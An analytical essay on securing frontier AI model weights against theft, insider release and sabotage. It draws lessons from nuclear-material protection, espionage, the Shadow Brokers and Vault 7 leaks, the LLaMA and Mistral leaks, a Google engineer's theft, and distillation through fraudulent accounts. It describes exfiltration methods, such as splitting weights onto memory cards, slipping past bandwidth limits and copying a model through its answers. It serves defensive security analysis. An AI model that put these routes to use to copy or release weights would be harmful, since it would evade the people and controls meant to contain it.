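| November 2025 | AI data centre under construction in Meudon, France | Anarchists set fire to the site | Oppose surveillance and AI weapons |
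| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | An anarchist network cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Disrupt fossil fuels and AI data centres |
| 3 April 2026 | Major institutions in Italy | Police arrested a man in Rome accused of preparing terrorist acts | Destroy modern technological society |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis city councillor | Someone fired 13 shots and left a note reading "No Data Centers" | Oppose a local data centre |
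| 7 April 2026 | Technology centre under construction in Pisa, Italy | Anarchists used incendiary devices | Oppose military research |
| 10 April 2026 | Home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | A man threw a firebomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters | Stop AI from endangering humanity |

Lubrano finds a convergence on similar targets but no coordinated international campaign. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports that police considered the Indianapolis shooting isolated, but The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, saw that month's attacks as a shift from symbolic protest to targeting individuals. The suspect in the Altman case, a 20-year-old from Texas, faces charges including attempted murder and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors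 allege he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

Five days after the firebombing, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that someone was going to kill a senior executive, and the incident ended without violence. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, also report that a man who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children. Neither man is known to have sought a model. A thief might also try to gain access by following staff through a door or applying for a job under a false name, though a thief who reached the lobby would still be far from reaching a storage server.

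Someone who wants to stop AI has an obvious reason to damage a data centre but little reason to release the models inside. Veilleux-Lepage describes two kinds of opponent who are less predictable. One is the demonstrative attacker, who breaks in to expose poor security and force the government to regulate. His historical example is Greenpeace, which crashed a drone into a building at a French nuclear plant in 2018. A similar activist might copy a model to prove it was possible, without considering that someone else could steal the copy.

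The other is a researcher who comes to believe that the company is building something catastrophic and that no institution will intervene. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning leaked secrets in the hope that publicity would lead to change. Veilleux-Lepage argues that an AI researcher who thought publicity would take too long might turn to sabotage, such as tampering with a model. He knows of no AI researcher or developer who has committed or planned political violence.

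### Whether anyone has done it

Neither Lubrano's timeline nor the attacks Veilleux-Lepage discusses include a terrorist group stealing a frontier model or an outsider deliberately releasing one. This is only weak evidence that neither has ever happened, because both researchers were studying violence, a quiet theft would leave nothing for them to record, and a company that discovered one might not announce it.

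A suspect's motive can remain unclear even after an arrest, as a recent case shows. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in November. No public information connects him with terrorism or an attempt to free a model.

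### Small samples and stated attitudes

Aum and al-Qaeda both failed to obtain a nuclear weapon, but two failures are only weak evidence that such groups can't succeed. Even if each group had a 78% chance of success, two independent attempts would both fail about one time in twenty. The obstacles that stopped them are better evidence than the number of failures, and several of those obstacles are weaker for a group trying to steal or free an AI.

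Surveys have larger samples, but they are used to detect something much rarer. Suppose 1,099 randomly chosen US adults were asked whether they would free an AI, and all honestly said no. The true share who would free one could still be almost 0.3%, or roughly 700,000 adults, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Stated approval is also a poor guide to action. Veilleux-Lepage cites an Emerson College poll from December 2024, taken about a week after a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In it, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable, yet hardly any of them have attacked an executive. High support for freeing AIs would likewise be weak evidence of how many people would attempt it, and a poll of the general public would include few, if any, of the people who have access to the weights.

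## The record of nuclear security and how far it carries over

Governments have protected small quantities of extremely dangerous nuclear material from spies, thieves and saboteurs since the 1940s. Their record is more direct evidence of how a guarded site would hold up under attack than surveys or motives, which reveal little about it.

### How nuclear sites keep people out

A nuclear site's defences start with a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that the site must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites in the United States, has included such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may enter in several groups at different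 points, with help from an insider who supplies information or disables alarms. The text also covers vehicle bombs, cyber attacks and internal threats, with exemptions for some sites.

RAND's attacker classes could serve a similar purpose for AI companies, but they began as advice from a research organisation, not as law. Nuclear operators can also leave the strongest attackers to the government. In the United States, a separate federal rule excuses reactor owners from defending against an enemy of the country, such as a foreign state. An AI company can't ignore foreign states, because their intelligence services have strong reasons to steal its weights.

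The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, advises governments to match protection to the possible consequences of a theft. It recommends the strictest protection for Category I material, which means at least 2 kg of plutonium, or at least 5 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Operators keep this material in an area with extra protection inside a larger protected area. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop text on the IAEA's recommendations, calls this the inner area.

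These layers only have to delay an intruder until guards arrive. If guards need five minutes, the barriers between the first alarm and the material have to take longer than that to get through.

Insiders can walk past most barriers, so sites also keep accounts of their material. They compare what they should have with what they do have:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries - shipments - closing stock

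The amount of nuclear material missing from a facility's accounts is rarely zero, because some sticks to pipes and equipment. Operators therefore set a limit and investigate when the missing amount exceeds it. The IAEA recommends accounting to catch an insider who steals a little at a time. The two-person rule also guards against this by requiring at least two authorised people to be present when anyone handles the material, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

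Some nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, coded locks that block the arming signals and work even after a theft. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A thief without the code can't set off the weapon as its designers intended, but a skilled group could still take it apart and try to reuse its fissile uranium or plutonium.

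### Two break-ins

On 8 November 2007 two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba, South Africa's main nuclear research centre. The site held about 220 kg of highly enriched uranium from the six atomic bombs built under apartheid, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation. One group, of four men, cut through an electrified fence, disabled alarms and walked to the emergency control centre. The other breached the fence about a mile away. The supervisor due to work that night had swapped shifts with a colleague, who brought her dog and her fiancé, Anton Gerber. The dog's barking alerted Gerber, and his fiancée phoned for help as the men burst in. They shot Gerber in the chest and fled. Security forces never confronted either group, and eight years later the police had charged no one.

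Nobody has established what the men wanted. South African officials called the raid a routine burglary, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that the intruders stole a computer. It also says that visiting IAEA experts found no evidence of a threat to sensitive nuclear areas. The Center for Public Integrity points out, however, that the South African government had to approve the experts' statement. Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser, rejected the burglary explanation: "Nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt security fence to steal someone's cellphone." People familiar with a confidential investigation for the site's operator told the Center that the raiders had inside help and were probably after the uranium.

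Both accounts agree that the outer defences failed. The operator itself said the men knew about the security measures beforehand, so information about a site's defences may be worth protecting almost as carefully as the material. The raid is much weaker evidence about the inner defences, because the men never reached the vault.

Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, budgeted about $150 million for security in the 2012 financial year. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, defaced the outside of the uranium store and beat its wall with a hammer, but did not get inside.

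The alarms worked, but the guards and other security equipment failed. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that one important camera had been out of service for about six months. Another camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards mistook the hammering for maintenance work. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the activists only when they came up to his vehicle to surrender.

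Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent. One contractor ran the security equipment and another employed the guards. This division closely resembles the stovepiping that Pittman and colleagues criticised in AI containment. The guards' employer had also dropped nightly interior patrols after the government told the site to plan for a smaller security budget.

Before the break-in, officials had rated Y-12 highly, relying on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012, a federal review of the alarm system found that it was very likely to detect intruders. An AI company could likewise install every measure that RAND recommends and still fail because nobody responded to an alert. A realistic mock attack would be better evidence of security than a list of installed equipment.

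The NRC has run such exercises at nuclear power plants since 1991, but it will stop leading them by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will then lead them while the NRC observes. In June 2026 the NRC also proposed replacing some detailed security requirements with performance-based ones. Its chairman said this would remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) responded that the changes would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. Performance-based rules need demanding tests to show whether a site performs well, and Y-12 illustrates the risk of letting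 operators assess themselves.

### A theft that the accounts missed

Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he weighed and handed out highly enriched uranium. In 1992 prices were rising much faster than his pay, and he wanted a new refrigerator and gas stove. Between May and September he repeatedly waited until his colleagues were out of the room, then took 50 to 70 grams home. He kept it on his balcony and ended up with 1,538 grams, enriched to about 90%. He later described the theft in a Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong.

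The plant's accounts did not reveal the theft because, as Camp explains in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Luch tolerated unexplained losses of up to 3% and Smirnov took about 1%, in 25 to 30 small thefts. He worked alone, and there were no radiation detectors at the exits. The police caught him by chance at a railway station while he was talking to neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. Camp, who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks a two-person rule, stronger physical security and a better security culture would probably have helped to detect or prevent the theft.

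Smirnov's haul contained only about a quarter of the uranium-235 needed to reach Category I. At his pace, reaching that threshold would have taken roughly a year. Someone stealing a model could be just as patient. If they split a two-terabyte file into 30 parts, each would be about 67 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory card. Accounting might eventually have exposed Smirnov if the plant had set a lower limit for losses, but it would never expose someone copying a model, because the original file would still be complete. An AI company therefore has to monitor the movement of data rather than what remains in storage.

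The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) states that insiders took part in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. The cases whose details are unknown might be different, but an outsider who broke in alone would usually leave more traces than a trusted employee.

Insiders can also damage a site without taking anything. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium then expanded surveillance and applied two-person and even three-person rules more widely.

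### What the IAEA's figures count

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8%, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. In another 24%, the intent was unclear. Only 14% of all incidents concerned nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium. Most seizures of material that might be usable in weapons involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

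The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which thieves may take for resale or scrap value. Almost 55% of the thefts took place during authorised transport, and the share rose to nearly 70% over the past decade. In more than 59% of the transport cases, the material is still missing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Thieves seem to do best when material is away from its usual protection, which fits RAND's warning that attackers will look for the least secure copy of a model.

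The database is a poor basis for estimating risk, although the absence of large seizures since 1994 is encouraging. Its 145 participating states report voluntarily, and only 34 of them reported anything in 2025. The number of reported incidents rose that year from 147 to 236, mostly because of late reports about earlier years. Undiscovered thefts never enter the database, and Smirnov's would have been one of them if he had avoided his neighbours. The figures also don't show how many people tried to rob a well-guarded site and gave up.

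IAEA guidance acknowledges that the probability of an attempt is very difficult to estimate. It suggests that planners may assume an attempt is certain and concentrate on whether it would succeed. In symbols, if a is the probability that someone attempts a break-in during a year and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, the yearly risk at one site is roughly

q = a × p

Setting a to 1 makes q equal to p, which site owners can at least investigate with mock attacks. This assumption probably overstates the risk at a remote uranium store. It overstates the risk less at a leading AI company, because RAND expects the leading cyber powers to mount many operations. If there are several attempts a year, it could even understate the risk.

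### Stealing knowledge

Model weights are information, so atomic espionage may be a closer precedent than uranium theft. The US Army put Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, fenced it and censored the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, joined the laboratory in August 1944 as part of a British team. British officials had cleared him despite reports of his communist links.

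In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Nothing was missing from the laboratory for an inventory to detect, and work there carried on as before. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following January. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on similar secrets, but the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. At least two scientists on the most secret project of its time were spying for the same country without knowing about each other.

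Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Stolen weights could save a thief much more because the training is already done, which is like stealing the plutonium along with the design.

### Uranium and weights compared

The following table compares the position of someone guarding fissile material with that of someone guarding weights.

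| Feature | Fissile material | Model weights | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a loss | The stock shrinks, though small thefts can pass as normal losses | The original stays complete | Nuclear guard |
| Copying | Impossible, so every bomb needs its own material | Easy and almost free | Nuclear guard |
| Detection at a distance | Detectors can pick up radiation at a gate, though shielding weakens it | A file gives off nothing; only its movement over a monitored network is visible | Nuclear guard |
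| Size | A bomb's worth fits in a bag | The file fits on a small drive but is slow to send over a narrow connection | AI guard on the network, neither at the door |
| What a thief needs to use it | A bomb design, specialists and a laboratory | Suitable computers and competent engineers | Nuclear guard |
| Recall after theft | Police can seize all of it | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy | Nuclear guard |
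| Daily use | Material can stay in a vault for years | A public service needs the weights on many machines every day | Nuclear guard, unless the AI is also in storage |

Size is the only feature in the table that favours people guarding an AI over those guarding nuclear material. The Center for Public Integrity puts the uranium needed for a bomb at about 15 kg, which takes up less than a litre, and guards cannot change that. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If its guards limit the connection to ten megabits per second, it takes more than 18 days, which gives them time to notice the theft. But a thief who can plug in a portable drive avoids the delay, in which case the AI's guards have to search people, as nuclear guards do.

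Luch had no detectors at its gate, and Smirnov wrapped his containers in lead for the train journey, which would have made the uranium harder to detect. Still, nuclear guards at least have a physical signal to look for. A stolen model may be easier to spot once the thief runs it, but a rented machine running it looks much like one running a legal model.

People guarding an AI have some other advantages. Encryption works like the permissive action links that lock nuclear weapons, except that a thief could salvage plutonium from a locked bomb but nothing from an encrypted weights file without the key. But encryption doesn't protect the weights while they are decrypted for use. A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. An AI company can delete its weights in minutes if it no longer wants the risk of keeping them, while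 the United States spent years trying to persuade South Africa to give up or dilute the uranium at Pelindaba.

Of these features, copying and recall probably matter most, because they determine whether a theft can be put right. Luch's security failed 25 to 30 times, but the police still recovered the uranium before anyone could use it. A single undetected copy of a model's weights could be beyond recovery within hours. So even if an AI company achieved the same yearly risk of theft as a well-run uranium store, its security would protect the public less well, because a theft would be harder to put right.

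### Three ways to keep AI from terrorists

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that states have limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling the materials and knowledge needed to make them. They propose three similar levers to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states:

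- **Compute security:** governments license the sale of advanced AI chips, record where each chip goes and send inspectors to check. The chips' built-in software could verify which country they are in and shut them down if someone moves them without permission.
- **Information security:** companies limit access to model weights and look for insider threats, while governments help them vet staff and share intelligence about attackers.
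- **AI security:** developers add safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

AI security does little once someone has stolen a model. Compute security can still help by restricting the thief's access to chips, much as denying a uranium thief a laboratory would. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

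Chip controls are better at stopping someone from building a leading model than from using a stolen one. Training takes an enormous number of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer, and a thief could rent them from someone who bought them legally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that chip features won't give perfect security and present them as an addition to export controls.

That leaves information security as the main protection against theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to withstand well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, but they consider security against the most capable states implausible. They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years and would require removing many foreign researchers and moving the remaining staff somewhere isolated. By their account, more than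 a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Even these measures might not be enough, since Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, an isolated site.

Hendrycks and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that someone would free an AI. Some people in the field believe in unrestricted access to technology, and others believe that AIs themselves should be free. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable". An insider with such views might release a model's weights to the public, which they consider potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower. A superpower would probably keep its copy to itself, while anyone, including terrorists, could download a public one.

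Their distinction is persuasive for the first theft, but other thieves could then target the state's copy. Belfield envisages stronger protection. He wrote in 2024 that no AI company met SL3, and that companies might eventually need intelligence agencies' help to reach SL4 and SL5. The two positions differ partly because Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the higher levels would drive away the talent the companies depend on.

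### Sabotage as a deterrent

For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, others would sabotage its project for fear that it would either succeed or lose control of the AI. The threat of sabotage would then deter the state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the destruction of both.

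MAIM's measures escalate in steps, starting with spying on an AI company's communications and staff, then stealing weights and covertly disrupting training. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. The covert measures include bribing or coercing insiders to alter weights or training data. Theft and sabotage, which the nuclear world treats as crimes to prevent, are therefore partly tools of stability under MAIM.

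Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a state's data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as normal construction, could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders. They also recommend that states formally agree not to fortify data centres this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

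Deterrence also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A state might overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Inspections would make mistakes less likely, but they depend on cooperation between states that are threatening to sabotage each other.

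MAIM conflicts more directly with containment, because it works only if foreign states can get at the systems where the AI is trained, and containment is meant to keep outsiders away from them. A company could try to make its security good enough to stop a terrorist group but not a superpower. RAND's scale leaves a wide gap between the two, though the gap would shrink if a state lent its tools to a terrorist group. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service might also go further than the service asked, for example by releasing a model instead of damaging it.

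MAIM offers little protection against terrorists. A group running a stolen copy on rented machines has no large data centre to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that such groups are less predictable than states, and therefore combine deterrence with the three levers.

### An IAEA for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would help countries align their rules for advanced AI and check compliance. Companies would have to tell their governments how they protect weights, and the requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips. Governments could use the threat of this ban to press for better protection of weights, including in countries whose companies would otherwise spend little on security.

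The real IAEA has much less power over guards. Its recommendations on physical protection leave the details to each government, and its experts went to Pelindaba at the operator's request. South Africa refused American help with security after the raid, but later accepted upgrades when the United States offered $8 million and threatened to withhold reactor fuel. The United States got these upgrades by using its control over a scarce supply, after advice had failed, which supports Belfield's idea of making access to chips conditional.

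An AI agency would also have to update its rules much faster than the IAEA does. The IAEA published its current recommendations in 2011, and governments are only now revising them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who wrote them scarcely anticipated today's drones, cyber attacks and AI. If rules for guarding model weights went fifteen years without an update, they would outlast many generations of the models they were supposed to protect.

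## Past thefts of secret hacking tools and AI models

Thefts of software are a closer precedent for the theft of an AI than thefts of uranium, because a thief can copy software or model weights and leave the originals in place. Intelligence agencies spend heavily on secret hacking tools and keep them on guarded networks. Two American agencies with large hacking operations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had tools exposed in 2016 and 2017.

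### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools online and offered more to the highest bidder. The tools came from the Equation Group, a team of hackers widely suspected to be part of the NSA. The early releases included attacks on firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers gave away a larger collection, including EternalBlue, which could take over Windows computers through a flaw that the NSA had known about for several years without telling Microsoft.

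Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) described the investigators' theory that an NSA operative had left some of the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. The digital rights group EFF (2016) noted that, according to unnamed officials, this had happened about three years earlier and the NSA had learned of it soon afterwards. The agency did not warn the firewall makers, but set its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools and apparently saw nothing. Investigators also suspected Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of NSA data. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but it is unclear whether the Shadow Brokers got anything from him. The group's identity is still unknown.

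The security company Symantec found that Buckeye, a group of hackers with links to China, had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. In March 2016 Buckeye used a version of one called DoublePulsar, first against a target in Hong Kong and an hour later against a school or university in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017. Symantec's *Buckeye* suggests that the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, which would not have required breaking into the NSA.

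Microsoft released a fix for the EternalBlue flaw a month before the leak, but many people didn't install it. Within two weeks of the leak, attackers had infected more than 200,000 computers with the leaked tools. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

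In June, NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses Russian military intelligence officers of this and other attacks, and puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so the NSA's tools account for only part of that damage. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), WannaCry also caused billions of dollars in damage.

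EternalBlue was useless against any computer with Microsoft's fix installed. A stolen AI is harder to neutralise, because no update from its developer can disable a copy on someone else's machines. Other companies can fix the software flaws that the AI might exploit, but the AI may have many other uses.

### Vault 7

Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's hacking tools, had helped write them as a programmer at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which hacks foreign governments and terrorist organisations. The US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* says that managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered that administrator privileges be transferred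 from developers to another division.

Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his access, copy the backups of the entire tool archive and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive from home to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks began publishing it on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

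The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement, almost 11 months after it happened. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called day-to-day security on the network "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, removable drives had no effective controls, and nobody monitored what users did. Yet the network had passed its official security review and met every requirement the agency then had. The records were so poor that investigators could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

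The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the most valuable part of the archive, a folder called Gold that held the finished versions of the tools. Gold was better protected than the rest, and at several terabytes it was harder to carry away. RAND put leading AI models in the same size range, so size and a little extra protection might prevent the theft of a model's weights even from a badly run network. But the CIA based its judgement partly on WikiLeaks having published older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones, and there would be no such evidence if a thief published nothing.

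In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge said the full extent of the damage would probably never be known. The Department of Justice says the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Who did the damage

Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA, which suffered much of the known damage. SecurityWeek points out that the leak also made the tools available to foreign intelligence services, hackers and extortionists. By October 2017, however, WikiLeaks had released mainly user guides and limited source code, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave away working tools. Published model weights would be more like the Shadow Brokers' release, since anyone with suitable computers could use them immediately.

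The North Korean and Russian hackers who did the most damage with the NSA's tools probably didn't steal them, since anyone could download EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers may not have been the original thieves either. Their failure to find a good buyer may have made matters worse, because they ended up releasing the tools publicly.

In a more recent case, Peter Williams, a manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, and his company, which trades as Operation Zero. The sanctions covered four people and three organisations, some of them in the United Arab Emirates, according to Reuters (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says the network steals and resells American tools. Williams sold the tools for money and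 the broker bought them to resell, so any attack would be carried out by a customer whom Williams had never met.

An attacker who can't break into anything can still use an employee's access, even if the employee doesn't want an attack. Earlier estimates of risk tend to assume that the same person has both the skills and the motive.

### Two leaked AI models

The best-known leaks of AI models involved people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers. Meta decided case by case which applicants from universities, governments, charities and industry would get access. Approved applicants received the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

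The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but it could not remove files from private computers. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which would fit in 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Within days a programmer had released software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop.

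The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a capable model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace where a file came from but doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding that the copy be removed.

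RAND presumably had these cases in mind when it counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Neither model would be worth stealing now that much better ones are free to download. The leaks are weak evidence about break-ins, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders. They are stronger evidence that leaked weights are hard to recover, since Meta had lawyers, money and a clear legal claim and still could not get its weights back.

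### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). During this period a Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

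Ding took know-how for building the machines that train AI, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights. The trial evidence involved more than 2,000 pages, which would fit on any phone, so data transfer limits that slow the theft of terabytes of weights would barely hinder a theft like his.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as for the benefit of China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the trade-secret convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*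 (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026) reported $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him.

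The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when weighing whether Ding, a former Google engineer, had worked with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description also suggests weaknesses in Google's defences, since Ding still managed to copy confidential files for a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. A disciplined spy with the same access would presumably have done better.

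### Copying a model through its answers

If Symantec is right about Buckeye, the group copied a secret tool by watching someone use it. Distillation applies a similar idea to AI. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, although the original's weights never leave the server. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build rival systems.

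In a joint warning in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of four American developers.

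That February, Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange were four kilobytes of text, or very roughly 1,000 tokens, they would total about 64 gigabytes, around 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model. Security staff watching for a large outgoing file would see nothing unusual, because all of the text would leave through the channel Anthropic had opened for customers.

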